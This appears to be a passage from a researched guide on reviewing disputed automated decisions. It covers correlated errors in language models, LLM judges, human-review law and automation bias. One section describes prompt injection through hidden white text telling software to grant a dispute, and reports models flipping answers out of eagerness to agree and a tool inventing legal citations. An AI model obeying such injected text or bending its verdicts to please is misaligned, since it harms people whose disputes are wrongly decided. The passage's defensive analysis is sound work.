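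Gorbett and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. They tested 15 models that anyone can download on claims with known answers, and read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. Pairs from different families still accepted the same false claims almost as often as pairs from one family, 8.9% of the time against 9.8%. When the verdicts were read another way, pairs from different families did slightly worse. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so operators will learn more from testing a particular pair on their own past disputes than from knowing that the two models come from different suppliers.

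Better models make fewer errors in total, but a second opinion from another good model is less likely to catch the ones that remain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On a test with three wrong options per question, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made the models.

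Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each picked a model at random to rank the same applicants for the same job, and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been unrelated, fewer than 1% would have got none. Some of the overlap is legitimate, because all 20 employers should reject an unsuitable applicant. But an applicant whom the first model misjudged had less chance of an interview with the other 19 employers than if the models' errors had been unrelated.

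### Do more models help?

Using a different model for the second review modestly increases the variety of findings. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model shared 52.2% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37% to 46%. These figures don't measure whether the findings were correct.

Majority votes among models have been disappointing. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their majority verdict with that of 100 people. The models made so many of the same mistakes that the nine were worth about two independent votes. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the panel scored 72.0% and the best single model 71.8%. On two other sets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. When all nine agreed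 on the main set, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent models of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong together.

People disagree about many of these questions, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But the pattern also appears on legal questions with a set answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote among them scored 84.3%, lower than the best single model's 90.5%. Disagreement between models is still a good reason to involve a specialist, but agreement doesn't prove that their answer is right.

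Human reviewers share some of these blind spots. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that the abnormalities radiologists find hard to diagnose on mammograms are also hard for AI.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model could read Ruth's clinic letters, compare the appointment dates with the date of the flight and conclude that she was still in the country. Whether it should decide her case depends on how well such models handle rules, evidence and argument.

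Language models are now very good at applying a rule to settled facts. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 a case that other researchers had put to 61 US federal judges. It asked which state's law applied to an accident in which a driver had injured his passenger. Kansas limits damages for pain and suffering to $250,000, while Nebraska has no limit. Versions of the case varied the place of the accident, the test for choosing between the states' laws, and which party was more sympathetic. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, compared with 52% of the time for the judges. In Posner and Saran's earlier study, *Judge AI* (2026), language models also ignored a defendant's sympathetic character in a war crimes case, although it had influenced human judges.

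The comparison is slightly unfair to the judges because some versions used a flexible standard rather than a fixed rule, and, as Posner and Saran acknowledge, a judge may have had good reasons to depart from the expected answer. The judges and GPT-5 also received findings of fact, so neither had to decide whom to believe. The result is a good reason to trust software to work out whether thirteen weeks have passed since a known date, but much weaker evidence that it can tell whether Ruth's letters are genuine.

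### Speed, cost and consistency

Software can answer a single dispute in seconds, and it also makes large corrections practical. If a bank discovers that a supplier sent it outdated records for a month, it can correct the records and rerun every application from that month overnight, which might take specialists years. The rerun includes applications from people who never complained.

Conventional software's consistency also makes it easier to test, because the operator can run a new version on thousands of old disputes before anyone relies on it. Language models are less consistent. Posner and Saran cite an experiment in which some older models changed their answers to as many as half of the legal questions, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. An operator can still test them in advance but has to run each case several times.

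Large online platforms use software for much of their original moderation but are more cautious with appeals. According to *User Appeals*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), platforms often limit automation to three uses: choosing which appeals staff should read first, deciding the appeals that have the least impact on users, and rejecting appeals from people who have abused the system. One reason is that appeals are meant to catch errors made elsewhere. Platforms also receive far fewer appeals than original reports, so they have less data for training software.

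Platforms also reject some appeals by rule, such as those that arrive too late, without deciding whether the user is right. An operator should check these rejections too, since someone locked out of her account may have missed the deadline because she couldn't read the notice.

A platform can decide an appeal by repeating the original review as closely as possible. TSPA notes that this makes decisions consistent but can repeat an error that the original process caused. Asking users for context can help correct such an error, but the context may be false and takes longer to check. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a system in which models decide easy moderation cases and give human moderators relevant rules and reasons for the hard ones. The EU's Digital Services Act prohibits most platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means.

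### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

Arbitration is a private alternative to court, in which the parties agree to let an arbitrator decide their dispute. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association began offering an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes between two parties that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both parties have to agree to use it. The process then has five main steps:

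1. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal sources.
2. The software summarises these, and the parties check and comment on the summaries.
3. The software analyses the main issues and drafts a decision with brief reasons.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft and can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it.
5. The arbitrator signs the final decision, which normally binds the parties.

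Filing a claim costs $2,500, which includes the human arbitrator's fee. The association can remove cases that don't fit the process. Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* reports that the association trained the tool on arbitrators' reasoning from more than 1,500 construction cases.

The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* puts the savings at 35–45% of the cost and 20–25% of the time. The smaller time saving makes sense because the software can't shorten the ten business days each side has to prepare its submission.

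A person decides every case, so this isn't strictly automated re-evaluation. It is also a first decision on a dispute between companies, which can usually afford lawyers and have chosen the process. But letting people check the software's summary of their case is worth copying. If software summarised Ruth's letter as "claimant returned from her trip in April", she could correct that before it affected the decision.

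The parties have less protection in the later steps. They don't see the software's analysis of the issues or its draft decision, so they can't point out faulty reasoning before the arbitrator signs. They then have ten business days to request corrections, but only of clerical, typographical or calculation errors. Catching faulty reasoning therefore depends on the arbitrator's willingness to question a well-written draft. Savings in time and cost don't measure whether arbitrators do this. A better test would be to give some arbitrators drafts with known errors and count how many errors they find.

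In August 2025, a Montreal arbitrator who relied on an AI tool without checking its output decided a healthcare dispute in favour of a health authority. The tool had made up every legal citation in his decision, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026). A court annulled the decision in April 2026 and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator, as Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* (2026) reports. The court didn't forbid arbitrators to use AI. The parties had waited more than eight months to learn that they had to start again, and someone with a small dispute and no lawyer might never have discovered the problem.

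Ordinary software can catch invented sources by checking that every rule cited in a decision exists and that every quotation appears in the file. It won't catch cases where the model misunderstood a real rule. Suttle and Lillis noticed that models occasionally named one party as the winner after reasoning that favoured the other, so someone should check that the reasons support the result.

### Persuasive and manipulated text

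A reviewer should be open to argument, but a model can be too easy to persuade. Suttle and Lillis had four language models write arguments for each side of their 15 appeals and asked other models to decide. The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on which model decided, compared with the 50% expected if the quality of the advocate had made no difference. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials.

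In most disputes with an operator, only the affected person writes an argument. Suttle and Lillis tested one-sided persuasion by showing each model an argument against the conclusion it had reached on its own. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer in as few as 7% of trials, while a version of the much smaller Qwen3-32B did so in 93%. These were hard cases without an agreed answer, so a change wasn't necessarily a mistake. But the range is wide enough that the operator's choice of model could affect the outcome of a dispute more than the strength of the person's case.

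Small design choices also matter, such as whether the model sees its own earlier decision. One version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer in 11% of trials when it saw only the opposing argument, and in 55% when it also saw its earlier decision. Suttle and Lillis link this increase to training that makes models too eager to agree with the user. For one version of GPT-5.1, the rate fell from 19% to 6%. An operator that includes the original decision in the file therefore needs to test how this affects its own model.

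Even an ordinary explanation can make a model more lenient. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about images such as charts and medical scans. On average, the models rejected 42% of the wrong answers when no explanation was given, but only 30% when the same answers came with a plausible explanation. Deliberately persuasive arguments had about the same effect, so a filter for manipulative language would miss much of the problem.

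The explanations also reduced the share of correct answers that the models rejected, from 23% to 13%. Overall accuracy therefore fell by less than two percentage points, and an operator tracking only accuracy could easily miss the change. But the change matters a great deal if most disputes have no merit. Among the 1,000 disputes in the invented example, a shift of the same size would add about 102 wrong grants and only 21 correct ones.

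The effect was largest in models that anyone can download. Two of the six commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Telling the models to be cautious gave limited protection, and how much it helped varied by model.

People can also manipulate the input directly. Someone could forge a clinic letter, or upload a document with an instruction in tiny white text to grant the dispute. Security researchers call the second method prompt injection. It works because a language model receives both its instructions and the document as text and may not reliably distinguish them.

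One defence is to separate reading from deciding. The language model reads the documents and records facts, such as the date of an appointment, and the page where it found each one. The operator confirms important facts with the clinic or another outside source, and conventional software then applies the rule to them. Neither the person's eloquence nor a hidden instruction to grant the dispute reaches the software that decides. A hidden instruction could still make the model record a false date, which is why the outside confirmation matters. This arrangement can't assess an argument that the rule is unfair, but people should review those arguments anyway.

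### When software can close a dispute

An operator can reasonably let software close a dispute without a person if it meets these conditions:

- The exclusion rules allow it.
- Something relevant has changed since the first decision, such as the data, the evidence considered or the model.
- The software can obtain the evidence that would settle the dispute.
- The operator has tested the whole procedure on past disputes, counting repeated errors and wrongly reversed decisions separately.
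- The affected person can check the reasons against the records they rely on.

The condition about evidence is easy to overlook because a model can produce a confident answer without it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that when a model lacks the evidence for a fault, it misses the fault and sometimes reports others that don't exist. Acting automatically on its reports can then be worse than doing nothing. For example, software that has only the time Sam returned his bicycle can't determine whether the dock was broken without the dock's maintenance record.

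Even when a dispute meets the conditions, some signals should take it out of the software's hands:

- Repeated runs give different answers, or the answer changes when the operator reorders the documents.
- The model accepts both a statement and its opposite.
- The answer changes when the operator removes the person's argument but leaves the evidence.
- A document contradicts an official record or contains instructions to the software.
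- The reasons cite something that isn't in the file or the rules, or they support a different result.
- An important record is missing or unreadable.

These signals don't show who is right. For example, if removing the person's argument changes the model's answer, the person may have made a good point that the model would otherwise have missed, or may only have written persuasively, and a specialist can usually tell which.

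The test with opposite statements, from Gorbett and colleagues, is attractive because nobody has to know the right answer. Suppose an operator asks a model whether Ruth was abroad on a certain day in April and, separately, whether she was in the country that day. If the model says yes to both, one answer must be wrong. But if it says she was abroad and not in the country, it passes the test even if she never left. In the experiments, the test detected between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models shared in their written verdicts, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. An operator therefore has good reason to call in a person when a model fails the test, but needs more than a pass to close the dispute.

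Because signals like these miss some errors, *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) recommends that people who don't know the software's verdict also review a random sample of the cases it didn't flag, including those where several models agreed. If software closes 5,000 disputes in a month, an operator could give specialists 100 of them, chosen at random. If the specialists would have decided 12 differently and a second check confirms their decisions, the software has probably closed about 600 disputes wrongly. The operator should then reopen disputes that resemble those 12 and send new ones of the same kind to a person until it finds the cause.

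## Review by a qualified person

When software can't resolve a dispute, the operator usually sends it to a specialist. The specialist improves on the software only if she can find what it missed and act on it. A reviewer who sees the software's answer and just clicks "confirm" leaves the same errors in place and costs much more than the software. Whether a specialist does more than confirm the answer depends on her authority, the evidence she sees, her expertise, her time and her independence from the first decision.

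A reviewer who believes that Ruth Keller never boarded her flight but has no authority to restart the payments can only send a recommendation to a manager who hasn't read the clinic letters. If the agency doesn't give the reviewer those letters, her only evidence is the flight booking. A reviewer who doesn't know how hospitals record attendance may reject a genuine letter because it has no stamp, and one with four minutes per file doesn't have time to ring the clinic and check. A reviewer who designed the data match has to admit her own mistake before she can correct it.

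### Colorado's definition

Colorado's Act covers most of these points in its definition of "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained and have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must also consider the available, relevant primary evidence and may not "default to the system output". To understand that output, the reviewer needs enough information about its purpose, its main limitations, the categories of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it. The operator does not have to disclose its source code or other trade secrets to the reviewer.

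Primary evidence means the clinic letter itself, not an "absence confirmed" entry in the software's record. The ban on defaulting to the software's output is harder to check, because a reviewer who agrees with the software in 97 of 100 cases may be copying it, or the software may have been right in those cases.

The August draft of the rules in the Colorado Attorney General's *ADMT Chatbot Act Rulemaking* (2026) required the reviewer, whenever feasible, to be someone who neither made the original decision nor worked under the person who did. The reviewer's knowledge of the subject had to match the seriousness of the outcome. Training had to cover accuracy and objectivity, the information the software used, and enough of the subject for the reviewer to recognise when more evidence would help. Senior managers could not influence the reviewer's decision, and the operator had to protect the reviewer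 from retaliation.

Business groups thought this went too far. Crenshaw, commenting on the October revision for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that the Act requires only a trained person with authority to override, but the Act also has requirements on primary evidence, deference and access to information. AFSA (2026), the lenders' trade association, made a stronger point about time, warning in September that lenders might have two months or less to recruit and train reviewers, give them access to the evidence and set up the records. The Attorney General adopted the rules six weeks before the Act takes effect.

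The adopted rules keep the draft's ban on automated assistance. Staney quotes the words "may not assist" from them, and on December 3 he described them as adopted but not yet final. The other reviewer standards may have changed since August, so an operator should check them in the adopted text.

The Act's definition of automated decision-making technology probably narrows the ban, because it excludes calculators, databases, and tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate or draft material for human review. If the adopted ban uses the term in that sense, a reviewer can use software to translate a foreign medical letter, but she can't use it to estimate how likely the letter is to be genuine. Allowing summaries is a weakness, because a summary that omits Ruth's April appointment could decide her case as surely as a score would. The reviewer should therefore read the important documents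 herself.

California uses a shorter test to determine whether a person was really involved in the original decision. According to Zweifel-Keegan, that person must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. The test doesn't mention time, but Colorado's adopted rules do, in a list of evidence an employer can use to show that an AI score didn't drive a hiring decision. Staney reports that the list includes an independent analysis of substantial other information, the time reasonably necessary to do it, and relevant expertise. The list isn't part of the standard for reviewing disputes, but an operator could sensibly keep the same evidence for both.

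### Token review

Some companies have offered human review that amounted to very little. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said that employees at its Krakow office had examined the flags before closing the accounts. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court did not, because Uber hadn't shown what those employees knew or what qualified them to judge, and nobody had heard the drivers' side. The court concluded that the human role was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 of the GDPR applied.

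On the same day, the court ordered Ola, another ride-hailing company, to explain more of its automated processing of drivers' data, including the scores it used to estimate the likelihood of fraud. These scores matter to a driver seeking a real review because neither the driver nor the reviewer can challenge a suspicion of fraud without knowing its basis.

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for making fully automated decisions about drivers and failing to tell them the decisions were automated, according to *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026). The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Software had suspended some accounts over suspected fraud and permanently closed others over low ratings. The authority says the violations have stopped. Uber is appealing and says people now take part in these decisions and drivers can challenge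 them.

Professional qualifications don't prevent token review either. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), reporting for ProPublica, found that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared the patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and procedures, and the doctors signed off the mismatches in batches. Cigna replied that the system applied only to routine, low-cost procedures that patients had already received. But a doctor can't read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so the signature gave the patient no evidence about whether the treatment was necessary.

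One way to detect token review is to count reversals. Hennis suggests reviewers should depart from the software's decisions often enough to prove they can, and the Colorado Attorney General wrote in the August draft that a full reversal indicates a meaningful review. A reversal proves the reviewer had the power to make it, but an operator could improve its figures by letting reviewers reverse only the cases that cost it least. It is better to check which documents the reviewer opened, how long she spent on them, and whether she contacted anyone. An operator can also slip files with known answers into her work as part of its audits.

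### Matching the reviewer to the dispute

US health insurance law has some of the most detailed rules on who may review which decisions. Under the Department of Labor's rules for employers' health plans, the person who decides an appeal can't be the one who made the first decision or that person's subordinate, and may not defer to the first decision. If the refusal was based on medical judgment, the reviewer must consult a health professional with training and experience in the relevant field. This can't be the professional the plan consulted for the first decision.

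Other laws require a clinician to review the case before care is refused. Medicare Advantage plans must have a physician or another suitable health professional, with expertise in the relevant field, review any refusal for lack of medical necessity. Since January 2025, California has barred insurers from letting software refuse, delay or change care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issues may do so. Since July 2026, Arizona has required an insurer's medical director to review each refusal for lack of medical necessity individually, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

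These laws match the reviewer's expertise to the question in dispute. An insurer needs a clinician to decide whether a patient needs a back operation, but not to decide whether she paid her premium. This gives insurers a reason to describe a refusal as administrative. An insurer might say that the policy doesn't cover "experimental" surgery, for example, although only someone who knows the field can judge whether the surgery is experimental. A safer routing rule would send a dispute to a clinician whenever the answer depends on medical facts, even if the insurer calls the refusal administrative.

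It is less clear how closely the reviewer's field should match the dispute. A dermatologist is a licensed physician but would be a poor judge of spinal surgery. But requiring a close match leaves fewer reviewers, which lengthens the queue, and surgeons may be too ready to approve the operations they perform. Medicare's appeal rules take a middle course by requiring a physician with appropriate expertise, who need not share the treating doctor's specialty.

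An operator can do the same outside medicine by writing down what the reviewer has to judge and then looking for someone who can judge it.

| Dispute | What the reviewer has to judge | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth's stopped benefit | Whether she was in the country | A benefits officer who can check records with hospitals and airlines |
| Aisha's mortgage | Whether she can afford the loan, given her real debts | An underwriter with authority to lend that amount |
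| The student's essay | Whether her notes and drafts show that she wrote it | A teacher of the subject who didn't make the accusation |
| Tomasz's identity photo | Whether two photographs show the same man | Someone who scores well on a face-matching test |
| A refused back operation | Whether this patient needs it | A clinician who treats spinal conditions |

Tomasz's reviewer is given a face-matching test because a job title can be misleading about skill. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers compared photographs with the people presenting them, and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else. In a further comparison, they did no better than students. Some officers were very accurate, but their accuracy was unrelated to their training or years of service. For tasks that have right answers, an operator should therefore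 test its reviewers before relying on them.

### Do reviewers correct the software?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a biased system. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), 1,400 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from software. Some received advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one the researchers had programmed to be fair. Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. Fair advice made their choices less biased by gender, although their own prejudices still had an effect. In later interviews, participants said they had put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

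Experience offers some protection against bad advice, but not enough. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was correct, the least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 20% and 46%.

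A more encouraging study is Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's (2023) *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, which reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 2,854 people, 1,345 of them civil servants. Participants didn't follow advice from an algorithm more readily than the same advice from a human expert, though this doesn't mean that they judged the advice well. The result suggests that seeing any earlier answer may sway people, in which case a specialist who reviews a colleague's decision has the same problem as one who reviews an algorithm's.

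The best evidence of people rejecting software's recommendations comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. A fault caused their risk-scoring tool to display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it sometimes required a supervisor's approval. One plausible reason is that they had other information, including the caller's account and the county's records, whereas the radiologists saw only the image that the AI had supposedly read.

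The participants in these experiments weren't reviewing disputes. A reviewer who reads a complaint already knows that the decision may be wrong, and the complaint often points to the mistake. She may therefore defer less to the automated decision than these experiments suggest, but an operator shouldn't assume so without testing its own staff.

Reviewers can also give software too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with professional radiologists and found that AI predictions didn't consistently improve their diagnoses, while information about the patient did. The radiologists relied too heavily on their own view and treated the AI as an independent opinion, even though both had read the same X-ray. The paper concludes that unless radiologists stop making these mistakes, it is usually best to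 give each case to either a radiologist or the AI rather than both.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did slightly worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

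Software has improved since most of those experiments, so a person is now more likely to worsen its results on ordinary cases. But under the exclusion rules, specialists mostly receive disputes in which a person should be more accurate than the software. Colorado's ban on automated assistance rules out a further opinion from software, which may not have added much in these disputes.

### When two reviewers disagree

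Even two good reviewers who ignore the software may reach different answers. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) describe an insurance company that had its underwriters price the same cases. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. In *Refugee Roulette*, Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007) found that Colombians seeking asylum in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building.

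NetChoice, a technology trade association, warned Colorado that requiring too much human involvement would bring back inconsistency that well-designed software reduces. The asylum figures make this a serious objection, because an applicant assigned to the stricter judge would be much better off with a consistent rule, as long as the rule was roughly right.

Consistency is worth less in a dispute than in a first decision, because rerunning the system repeats any consistent error. A stricter reviewer and a more lenient one will make different mistakes, so a further review has a chance of correcting them. The operator can measure how often reviewers disagree by giving two specialists the same 50 files without telling either what the other decided. If they disagree on 15, the operator can find out whether they judged the evidence differently or read the rule differently, in which case the rule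 needs clearer wording.

### Feeling heard and getting the right answer

Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022), in *What's the Appeal?*, asked people to choose between review processes that differed in who did the review, how it worked and how long it took. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. In a separate survey, respondents rated human review with participation as the fairest process. Their reasons included dignity and having someone fully understand their situation, but also the likelihood of a favourable outcome.

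That last reason makes the ratings hard to interpret. If people call human review fair partly because they expect to win, their ratings may fall once they start to lose. In addition, the participants only imagined going through a review.

Offering an appeal doesn't always improve people's opinion of a decision. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) tested several kinds of appeal against a social media platform's decision to remove content. None of them led participants to see the decision as fairer, or the system as more accountable or trustworthy, than having no appeal did. Many participants used the appeal to object to automated moderation itself, which a reviewer of one account can't change.

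Satisfaction scores don't measure accuracy. A kind reviewer who telephones Ruth, listens for half an hour and then confirms a wrong decision may get a good rating, while one who restores her payments without speaking to her may get a poor one. An operator that watches only these scores could spend its money on improving reviewers' telephone manners instead of their decisions. It should have a second specialist check decisions for accuracy, and use surveys to find out whether people understood the answer and felt able to give their side.

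Hearing people out can also improve accuracy when it brings out new facts. Ruth might mention by phone that her sister had expected her at the airport and texted to ask where she was. That text is better evidence than anything in the agency's file, and no form would have had a field for it.

### A review procedure

The evidence on deference suggests that the reviewer should form her own view before she sees the software's:

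1. She reads the person's account and the primary evidence, contacts anyone who can fill a gap, and records a provisional decision and how sure she is.
2. She opens the software's score and reasons and looks for any fact that she missed.
3. She makes her decision and writes down her reasons, whether she confirms or reverses the original.
4. If the case is close, a second specialist decides it without seeing her answer, and a third person settles any disagreement.

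In the first step, the reviewer already knows that the software refused the loan or stopped the benefit, because people rarely dispute decisions in their favour. But the operator can hide the score, the stated reasons and the result of any automated re-evaluation. She then has less of the software's judgement to rely on than if she saw "refused, 93% likely to be abroad".

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this order in *Who Goes First?*, with 19 veterinary radiologists reading animal X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Because going first makes reviewers less likely to accept good advice as well as bad, it suits disputes in which the software is often wrong much better than it suits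 others.

Making a provisional decision first also takes time, and reviewers may dislike it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several ways of making 199 people think before accepting AI advice, such as asking for their own answer first. These reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. If a provisional decision takes ten extra minutes and a specialist costs $60 an hour, it adds $10 to each review. To justify that expense, the step would have to prevent at least one more wrong outcome than it causes in every 1,000 reviews if each dispute has $10,000 at stake, or 50 more if each has $200 at stake.

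The comparison in the second step helps the reviewer catch her own mistakes, but it also brings back the risk that she will defer to the software. To limit that risk, she could be allowed to change her provisional decision only if she can name the fact that changed her mind. Suppose she has decided that Ruth never left, and then sees that the software put the chance of her being abroad at 93% because of a flight booking. She has already considered the booking, so the score gives her no reason to change her decision. If the software also lists a card payment in a foreign shop in March, she should ask Ruth about it, since someone else, such as Ruth's sister, may have used the card. Under Colorado's Act, the reviewer should understand the factors behind the original output, so this comparison should be compatible with the ban on automated assistance, although asking software for a new verdict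 would not be.

Written reasons let the person check the decision and help the next reviewer assess it. They may also make the reviewer more careful. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people using an automated aid in a simulated flight task made fewer errors from deferring to it when they had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy. An operator should ask for the same explanation whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees with the software. Asking for reasons only when they disagree makes agreeing easier, as caseworkers using the Dutch benefits tool Avola might find. Fifteen minutes of writing costs $15 at the same rate, which is little compared with the loss of a home but far more than Sam's $4 late fee, so one sentence about the dock's maintenance record is enough in Sam's case.

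A second reader is the most expensive step, so it matters which cases get one. Suppose a specialist gets 60 of 1,000 disputes wrong and marks 200 as close calls, and 40 of her 60 mistakes are among those 200. If a second reader costs $60 per file and leads to the correction of half the mistakes, rereading the close cases costs $12,000 and corrects 20 mistakes, or $600 per mistake. Rereading the other 800 costs $48,000 and corrects 10, or $4,800 per mistake. These figures leave out the cost of settling disagreements. On these assumptions, a second reader for every case makes sense only if a mistake typically costs someone more than $4,800.

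Sending close cases to a second reader works only if the reviewer can tell which cases are close, and reviewers are sometimes wrong when they feel sure. The operator can test a reviewer's judgment by also sending the second reader a few cases she was sure about. The operator should not require a second signature only for reversals, because that makes reversals slower than confirmations and gives a reviewer with a full queue a reason to confirm.

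For Ruth, the procedure might take an hour and a half, including the call to the clinic. A small operator may not have a second specialist, or any specialist who had no part in the first decision. It could share reviewers with similar organisations or pay an outside expert for the few serious cases. If it can't do either, it should say so in its reply and tell the person where else she can take the dispute.

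### Can human review make a bad system look acceptable?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, studied 41 policies that call for people to oversee governments' use of algorithms. He argues that people are mostly unable to provide this oversight, such as by spotting when an algorithm is wrong. The policies therefore create a false sense of security, which helps governments justify using flawed or controversial algorithms. When something goes wrong, the blame also tends to fall on the front-line employee who was supposed to catch it rather than on whoever bought the system.

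He proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all. It would then have to produce evidence that people can oversee the algorithm in the way the agency claims. The public could examine both before the agency went ahead.

The first criticism applies less strongly to disputes than to routine oversight. A specialist handling a complaint has a reason to look for an error, and often has new evidence, while an employee monitoring thousands of correct decisions has little reason to stop at the wrong one. But the specialist's ability to find errors still needs proof, given the results of the experiments with radiologists and bankers.

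The second criticism is harder to answer, because it applies even when the review works. Suppose Ruth's agency wrongly stops 1,000 people's benefits, 300 of them complain, and specialists correct 290 of those cases. The agency can truthfully tell critics that trained people review every complaint and correct nearly every mistake they are asked to review, but 710 people are still without their benefits. If the agency had to defend its data match without mentioning the review, it would have to explain all 1,000 errors, and it would probably find that using boarding records cost less than employing specialists.

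Green's argument is a reason not to count the specialist's work in the software's favour. The operator should justify the software by the error rate it has before any review. Ruth should still have her specialist, who is the person most likely to get the payments restored this month.

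## Sending the rule itself for review

Ruth Keller's case calls for policy review as well as restored payments if the software applied a faulty rule exactly as written, or if many disputes have the same cause.

### What is wrong, and who can change it

When people say a rule is wrong, the fault may be in the policy, a threshold, a data source or a model. Different people usually control each one.

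| Fault | Example from Ruth's agency | Typical sign | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The benefit ends after thirteen weeks abroad, even if a strike stopped the claimant from flying home | Reviewers accept the facts and the calculation but think the result is unreasonable | The legislature or a minister if the limit is in law; senior managers if it is the agency's own practice |
| Threshold | The software stops payments when it puts the chance of absence at 60% or more | Reversals are most common just above 60% | The manager who answers for both fraud losses and wrongly stopped payments |
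| Data source | An airline's file doesn't show who failed to board | Reversals involve one supplier or start on one date | The agency can stop using the file, but only the airline can correct it |
| Model | The software underestimates how often people with long illnesses miss flights | Reversals are common in one group, although the data is right | The agency's technical staff or the company that supplied the model |

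Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* includes requests to change all of these things. The Oversight Board is a body that Meta funds to review decisions about content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. In recommendations that Meta answered in 2026, the Board asked for a privacy policy exception for adults who post their own personal details in political speech. It asked that the follower thresholds Meta uses to select journalists' accounts for secondary review reflect the size of the local market. It also asked for more examples of hateful emoji use in training data and a change to the algorithm that ranks cases for in-house review.

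Changing the wrong part of a rule can make things worse. If Ruth's agency responds to complaints about unused bookings by raising its threshold from 60% to 80%, it will miss more people who have left the country. Someone with an unused booking and a score of 93% will still lose her benefit.

### How many reversals should trigger a review?

Suppose reviewers normally reverse 8% of disputed decisions under the agency's booking rule, and they finish 150 disputes in a quarter. If nothing has changed, they would be expected to reverse 150 × 0.08 = 12. The usual chance variation around that number, its standard deviation, is √(150 × 0.08 × 0.92), or about 3.3. This quarter they reverse 27, about 4.5 standard deviations more than expected. Chance alone would produce 27 or more about six times in 100,000.

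The agency could set its alarm lower. With 150 disputes, chance produces 21 or more reversals just under 1% of the time. But an agency that watches 500 rules, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, should expect about five false alarms every quarter even if all the rules are sound. If each alarm starts a full review, the staff will soon learn to ignore the alarms.

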